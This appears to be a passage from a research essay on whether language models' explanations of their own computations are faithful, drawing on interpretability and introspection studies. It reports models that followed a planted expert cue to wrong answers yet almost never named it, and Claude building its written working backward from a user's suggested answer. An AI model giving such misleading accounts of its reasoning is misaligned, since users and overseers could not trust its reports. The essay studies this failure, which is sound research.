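These verdicts depend on the difference between leaving something out and getting it wrong. Philosophers of science have studied this difference because scientific models do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model of the solar system that describes only the planets' positions over time. On one view, such a model is not false about the planets' other properties, because it doesn't describe them. Other philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, think that a model can be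 false because it leaves out a factor that makes a causal difference.

One way to test an explanation is to ask what it implies would have happened if something had been different. An incomplete explanation leaves some of these questions open, but an explanation is wrong if it implies a false answer to any of them. For example, "I added the ones" doesn't specify whether Claude counted, recalled the answer or used a lookup feature, so it implies nothing about what would happen if we disabled one of these. It is a coarse description of a step that took place. "I carried the 1" implies that removing the carry would turn 95 into 85. If nothing in Claude behaves that way, the explanation contains a wrong step.

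A defender could reply that the carry is an idealisation, a deliberate distortion that makes something easier to understand, as when physicists treat an ice rink as frictionless. Newtonian mechanics is the usual example of a whole theory of this kind. Dorato argues in *Truth, Laws and the Progress of Science* that Newton's laws are true relative to some values of their quantities and inaccurate for others, rather than simply false. Newton's formula underestimates momentum by about 5 parts in a billion at the Earth's speed around the Sun, about 30 kilometres per second, and by about 13% at half the speed of light. Physicists can say in advance where the formula works and how large the error will be.

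The carry algorithm gives the right answer to every sum, but the claim is about Claude's steps, and for those the comparison with Newton fails if the parallel-pathway account is right. The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed that an idealisation is informative if a real system behaves more and more like the ideal one as its properties approach the ideal. For example, the smoother the ice, the more a puck moves as it would on frictionless ice.

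We can try this with the parallel pathways by making the size estimate more precise. Answers to ordinary sums become more reliable, but the method doesn't become more like carrying. Even with a perfect estimate of 95, changing the 6 to a 0 in the ones column alone gives 99, while the carry algorithm gives 89.

The carry potential that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B would meet Laymon's condition, because it behaves more like an exact carry as noise decreases. We also know where it works, since it should rarely fail except near whole numbers. If Claude adds this way, "I carried the 1" is an idealisation much like Newtonian mechanics.

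Even then, Claude's reply would differ from a physicist's, because the physicist knows about the friction and chooses to ignore it. Claude gave no sign that it was simplifying, and Lindsey and colleagues think it was imitating how people explain addition. An explanation produced by imitation could be a good approximation by luck, but the reader wouldn't learn from it where the approximation fails.

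A false explanation can still be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the number of planets, which is 8. Both 9 and 9 billion are wrong, but 9 is much closer. Similarly, "I carried the 1" is closer to the published circuit than "I started at 36 and counted up 59 times", because it gets the role of the 6 and the 9 right. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, uses the term "how-possibly" explanation for a description of how something could work, whether or not it does work that way. The school method is a good how-possibly explanation of the answer 95, but it is a mistake to present it as what the model did.

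### A cause that the explanations leave out

Carrying is hard to judge because both accounts lead to the same answer. An explanation is easier to judge when its cause visibly affects the answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) created cases like this by adding a known cause to the prompt.

The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once after the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always a wrong option. The three main models chose that option about 22% of the time without this cue and nearly 90% of the time with it. The models then completed the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because" in at most 48 tokens.

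| Model | Rise in choosing the cued option (percentage points) | Explanations that named the cue | The same, when the model had followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% | 1.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% | 3.12% |

The last column matters most, because a model that ignored the cue has no reason to mention it as a cause. Qwen3-8B named the cue in 16.7% of the cases where it resisted the cue, apparently to disagree with it. The token limit may have lowered the rates a little. Eftekharizadeh searched for mentions the automatic detector had missed and found eight, seven of which broke off just before naming the expert.

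These explanations are inaccurate at every level of description. Even at the computational level, which ignores how a model works, the cue is one of the inputs that determine the answer. Saying that a model chose X because of the content of the question implies that it would have chosen X without the cue, which is usually false. A coarser description could leave out how the cue worked, but it would have to mention the cue to explain why the model chose X. The explanations also fail to justify X, because X is wrong.

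This verdict applies to the explanations as a group, though some may be accurate. If the models that chose X without the cue also chose it with the cue, then about a quarter of the cued answers would have been the same without it. We can't tell from an explanation whether its answer is in that quarter.

Eftekharizadeh's main question was whether the models used the cue internally when they explained themselves, even though they didn't name it. Three kinds of evidence initially suggested that they did, but each failed a control in the three main models.

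Eftekharizadeh first looked for a small set of components that carried the cue's effect on the explanation, but the effect was too weak to distinguish these components reliably from random ones of the same type. Copying activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation shifted the model's predictions by 0.194, but activity from a run with a different cue shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the shift therefore came from inserting activity from another run, regardless of what that activity represented.

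Finally, the option the cue had named could be read from the models' activity with high accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction that held this information shifted the model's predictions by about 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. Erasing a random direction with similar geometry produced a smaller shift, but erasing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the original shift. The effect was undetectable in Qwen3-1.7B and negligible in Qwen3-8B.

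A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose the cued option 29.7 points more often and passed the test on one measure. But the changes along its cue direction were about three times as large as those in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that internal use of the cue is "not established", which leaves open whether it happens. We can judge the explanations without knowing this, because the answers alone show that the cue was a major cause.

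### Working backwards from the answer

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its calculation included the right quantities but reversed the dependence between them. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and Claude can't compute that cosine on its own. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude's written working gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4, when in fact the 0.8 was derived from the user's 4.

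Claude's written working goes from the cosine to the answer, but the attribution graph shows Claude working backward from the user's suggested answer to the cosine. Features for the user's 4 and for the multiplication by 5 activate features for 4 divided by 5, which produce the 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, Claude's working consistently arrived at the new suggested answer.

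For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Claude used the square root of 64, as it had written in its working. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude sometimes second-guessed itself but still got the right answer.

A simplification can drop or merge steps, but it can't make a cosine depend on what the user believes. Dorato's discussion of phlogiston describes a similar error. Before Lavoisier, chemists thought that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston, when in fact the objects absorb oxygen. Newton's laws become more accurate at lower speeds, but the phlogiston account isn't approximately true under any conditions. Dorato also rejects the idea that "dephlogisticated air" was just another name for oxygen. The same objection applies to defending Claude's explanation of 36+59 by using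 "the carried 1" as a name for whatever sets the tens digit.

Part of Claude's working on the cosine problem may still be accurate, because once Claude had written 0.8, it could have multiplied that by 5 in the ordinary way. The error is in where the 0.8 came from. The graph doesn't show why Claude paid attention to the user's hint, but the experiment with different hints doesn't rely on the graph, and it is enough to show that the calculation depended on the hint.

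### A test in five steps

The hint and the cue were in the prompt, so researchers could simply change them. For a step inside the model, they need a longer procedure:

1. Fix the level of the claim, and state which steps it says took place.
2. Derive a prediction about an intervention. This requires a location as well as an algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation must specify where in the network the algorithm runs.
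3. Test the prediction in the original model, not a replacement, and judge it mainly by the model's answer.
4. Repeat the test with a tool that has different weaknesses.
5. Compare the description with its best rival, including a dummy version that nobody believes.

The claim that Claude combined the 6 and the 9 is a good one to test because some of the necessary experiments have been done. It is an algorithmic claim about two digits and the last digit of the result. It doesn't specify whether Claude recalled or calculated the result, and it doesn't include a carry.

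If the lookup feature for a 6 and a 9 supplies the final digit, replacing it with the feature for two 9s should change a final 5 to a final 8, because 9 and 9 make 18. Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement in Claude itself as it predicted the year in the *Polymer* citation, rather than as it added 36+59, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

They don't report repeating this with another tool. The closest evidence is from Baeumel and colleagues, who swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B. Their results support the idea that models compute the last digit separately, but they can't confirm what a particular feature does in Claude. The fourth step is therefore only partly complete.

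Two rival descriptions fit these results less well. If Claude had memorised the year of the citation, removing the feature might have made it less certain, but that wouldn't explain why it chose exactly 1998. A better rival is that the feature doesn't combine anything and simply makes Claude more likely to write a 5. But such a feature should be active on every sum that ends in 5, including 1+4, and this one is specific to a 6 and a 9. Suppressing it also had only a weak direct effect on Claude's output, and most of the effect came through later features for the sum.

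Another of their examples makes the second rival explanation even less likely. When Claude completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, features for 4+5 were active although the answer contains no 9. These features pushed Claude towards writing 9, but they also activated features that used the 9 as an intermediate result. Lookup features can therefore contribute to a calculation without determining what Claude writes next. The claim about the 6 and the 9 is well supported overall, though it lacks a repeat on Claude and a dummy comparison.

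The strongest objection to this procedure is that an intervention can succeed even if the model doesn't use the variable, as happened with the imitation carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama. They suspect that sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the tool that found Claude's lookup features, could create similar illusions by merging two unrelated directions into one feature. Repeating a test with another tool doesn't help if both tools produce the same illusion.

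The dummy comparison is the best protection against this. A dummy carry worth 7 helped show that the apparent carry in Llama was false, and the scrambled labels served the same purpose in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. But researchers can compare a description only with alternatives that someone has thought of. Mueller and colleagues could have wrongly reported a carry in Llama if they hadn't considered the answer's tens digit as an alternative.

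A failed intervention is also inconclusive, so the procedure can rarely prove that a step inside a model didn't happen, though it can show that a description of such steps is better than the known alternatives. This limitation doesn't affect the conclusions about the cue and the hint, because those experiments changed the prompt and didn't have to find anything inside the model.

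## Against what standard have researchers scored models' self-descriptions?

Checking one step of one explanation can take several experiments, so researchers who want to score hundreds of self-descriptions need a quicker source of right answers. They have used the model's behaviour, the results of interpretability tools, and states they put into the model themselves. These sources give right answers at different levels of description, and none of the main studies scores a description of a whole method, such as carrying in addition.

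### The model's own choices

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences. They invented 100 characters, who each chose between two items of one kind, such as condos, that differed in five attributes. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always picked the option with the higher weighted total. They trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights.

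Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best predicted them. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the calculated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing from common sense. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people is about 0.80.

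The researchers describe the weights as part of an internal process, but their test works at Marr's computational level. The same weights might fit a model that multiplies each attribute by a number and adds up the results, or one that compares the options with examples it remembers from training. In arithmetic, a similar test would be to ask the model how much the answer to 36+59 would rise if the 36 became 38. The answer "by 2" is correct whether or not the model carries digits when it adds.

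Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) name two kinds of self-knowledge in *Me, Myself, and π*. A model's policy, π, gives the probability of each possible next token after a text s. Policy introspection means correctly computing some fact about the policy, written f(π, s), such as the fifth word of a reply the model hasn't written yet. Mechanistic introspection means correctly computing a fact that also depends on the model's parameters θ, written f(θ, π, s), such as which circuit the model uses.

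On Naphade and colleagues' benchmark, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. But the benchmark covers only policy introspection. Naphade and colleagues leave mechanistic introspection for later work, and consider it very limited even in large models. A model that could predict its answer to every two-digit sum would have excellent policy introspection about addition, but could still be wrong about whether it carries digits.

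### The results of interpretability experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested both kinds of self-knowledge in Qwen3-8B. To test the policy kind, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the original's answer, and to what. To test the mechanistic kind, they replaced some of the original's internal activity on "Paris is the capital of" with its activity on "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the completion would change, and to what. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

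| Model making the prediction about Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The trained Qwen scored 19 points lower on the question about its internal activity. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the level of description may not explain the whole gap. Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, although it mattered in about half. This resembles Eftekharizadeh's finding that models rarely named the cue they had followed.

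Qwen also predicted itself better than Llama predicted Qwen after the same training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models lack. But their third task suggests that a similar model can have this access too. When they trained models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, probably because the two have similar internal activity.

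These explainers don't have to remember or observe their own calculation. In the tasks about internal activity, the researchers insert the relevant activity into the explainer's prompt in place of a word, and the explainer interprets it. Claude was not given its internal activity in this way when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

### Could a model learn the tool's mistakes?

For the features, the standard was a set of labels that a language model had written from text on which each feature was active. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero for not matching the label. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to poor labels and about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentioned technical and computational terms, while the explainer correctly described phrases that draw a contrast.

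Some good descriptions therefore counted as wrong under this standard. But this check could not show whether the explainer had also learned to repeat bad labels, because a description that copied a wrong label would have scored high and so would not have been among the 100.

Other results suggest that models don't simply copy the labels. The trained explainer's descriptions predicted when features would be active slightly better than the original labels did. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. Without changing the model, they trained a small adapter that converts internal activity into a form the model can describe. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, text written to fit the new descriptions activated the intended feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the original labels. In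 a smaller Llama model, they also tested how well a description picks out existing text on which the feature is active. The new descriptions only tied with the labels on that test.

Training can thus reduce the effect of careless labelling, since unrelated mistakes tend to cancel. Errors in the features are more dangerous because both tests take the features as given. If a replacement model consistently leaves out an intermediate step, as the toy CLT did, a model trained on its graphs would probably learn to leave out the same step. It would also score well, because the test answers would come from the same tool.

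No study seems to have tested whether a model trained on descriptions from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) learns to repeat the CLT's omissions. Researchers could do so by using a CLT that is known to skip a step, then checking whether the model's self-descriptions skip that step too. If they trained Claude on graphs like the one for 36+59, it would presumably learn to say that it estimates the sum's size and works out the last digit, and to leave out carrying the 1 even if it also did that.

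### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders score descriptions without using labelled features. One copy of a model writes a short English description of a piece of internal activity, and a second copy tries to recreate the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recreated activity is close to the original. For three Claude models, the recreated activity captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original.

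Šekrst and Geld argue that this test shows whether a description identifies a state, but not whether it explains what the state does. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to identify the state, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, the description "6 plus 9, carrying the 1" might recreate some of Claude's activity very well because it mentions 6 and 9, even if Claude didn't carry anything.

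Anthropic's measurements partly support this. When the researchers deleted false claims about the text from the descriptions, the recreated activity worsened more if the claims were related to the text than if they were unrelated. So a false claim can improve the score by being close to the right subject. But the trends were noisy, and the researchers did not test claims about what a state does.

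In another experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme. They used the resulting difference in activity to steer Claude, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence that the state affects the rhyme, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, it comes from the intervention and not from the score for recreating the activity.

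### Putting the right answer into the model

Researchers can avoid depending on a tool's interpretation by creating the state that the model must report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded a model's activity on prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 had a 20% success rate, counting only cases in which it reported detecting something before mentioning the injected concept and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials with no injection, the Claude models in public use never reported an injected thought.

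This tests whether a model can report what one of its states represents, which belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, but not whether it can report the steps of its computation.

The score also depends on what counts as success. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, uses largely separate mechanisms to notice an injected concept and to name it. Removing the pattern of activity linked to refusing requests raised the rate of noticing from 10.8% to 63.8% and the rate of false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. But the model both noticed and correctly named the concept only 24.1% of the time, up from 4.6%.

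Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked models to say which position it was. Three open models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models did no better than chance at saying whether anything had been altered. Much of the disagreement is probably because Zou and colleagues chose the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that gave the best results, while Ferrara tested many kinds of alteration.

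The models in Ferrara's study contained the information they failed to report. In two of them, a probe detected alterations to the model's activity with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model trained to report the alterations was almost always right. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but reported lower confidence when its activity had been altered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that models can have privileged access on certain tasks in favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

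### Accuracy and causal grounding

Lindsey requires a self-description to meet four criteria before it counts as introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
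- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the state before describing it.

The last criterion excludes cases where a model says "I am thinking about love" only because researchers have stimulated the neurons that make it say "love". The experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

A description can be accurate without being grounded. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training. If Claude did carry the 1 but its explanation only recited the textbook method, removing the carry would change its answer to 85 but not its claim to have carried.

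A description can also be grounded in a real state but partly wrong about it. Perhaps the size estimate that makes Claude choose 95 over 85 also makes it write "I carried the 1". Changing the estimate would then change the explanation, but the explanation would still be wrong because the estimate isn't a carry. Whether the explanation meets Lindsey's second criterion depends on whether we take it to be about a carry or about whatever sets the tens digit. A vaguer report, such as "the 6 and the 9 affected the tens digit", could be grounded and true.

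*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily training can make a model's self-reports accurate without grounding them in the states they describe. The researchers trained models to report low-level facts about themselves, such as how active a particular neuron was on a particular word. These reports are at Marr's implementation level and can be scored against the activity measured in the model. After ordinary training, they closely matched the neurons' activity on new text. But when the researchers changed a neuron's activity during the run, the reports often failed to reflect the change, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the neuron's usual activity from other signals, which the researchers call causal bypass.

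The researchers largely fixed this by randomly changing the neuron's activity during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new value. The trained models also did better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the skill didn't extend to neurons or layers they hadn't been trained on. For neurons, the report was a number from an added output component rather than a sentence.

A model trained to report its carries could take a similar shortcut by checking whether the ones digits in the prompt add up to 10 or more. If the model did in fact carry whenever they do, all its reports on ordinary sums would be accurate. Researchers would have to change the carry inside the model to find out whether the reports depend on it.

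Training a model to describe itself can also change what it describes. Tang and colleagues switched off the effects of ordinary training while the model read the text, so that it processed the text exactly as it had before that training. Its reports then no longer followed changes to the neurons at all, even in early layers. They conclude that models can't report some of their natural signals until training changes how they process the text.

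### Comparing how a model decides with how it reports

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes a test for grounding that doesn't require reading the model's report. If a model uses the same internal parts to make a decision and to describe it, the description is more likely to depend on what drove the decision.

They repeated the experiment with invented characters on Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model's choices already fitted the characters' preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but it described those choices poorly (its reports correlated with them at only 0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

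The researchers then trained a small add-on for one new character on top of each version, and repeated this until they had 32 matched pairs. Both models in a pair made choices that closely fitted the same preferences, but only one reported those preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then compared the two sets of estimates. Their average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

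In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

As a further check, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

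The two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the test can't yet classify an individual model. Some accurate models had low scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest these might be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer for unrelated reasons. The preferences were also much simpler than most of what a model might report.

The test would be harder to apply to 36+59. Claude has to process the 6 and the 9 both to add the numbers and to write about adding them, so the two tasks would share some parts even if the explanation came from textbooks. Atkinson and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving general abilities in the frozen model, so that the add-on contained mainly the new preferences. No one has separated Claude's method of adding from the rest of the model like this. Even if someone did, finding shared parts would show only that the explanation draws on the calculation,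 not that it describes the calculation correctly.
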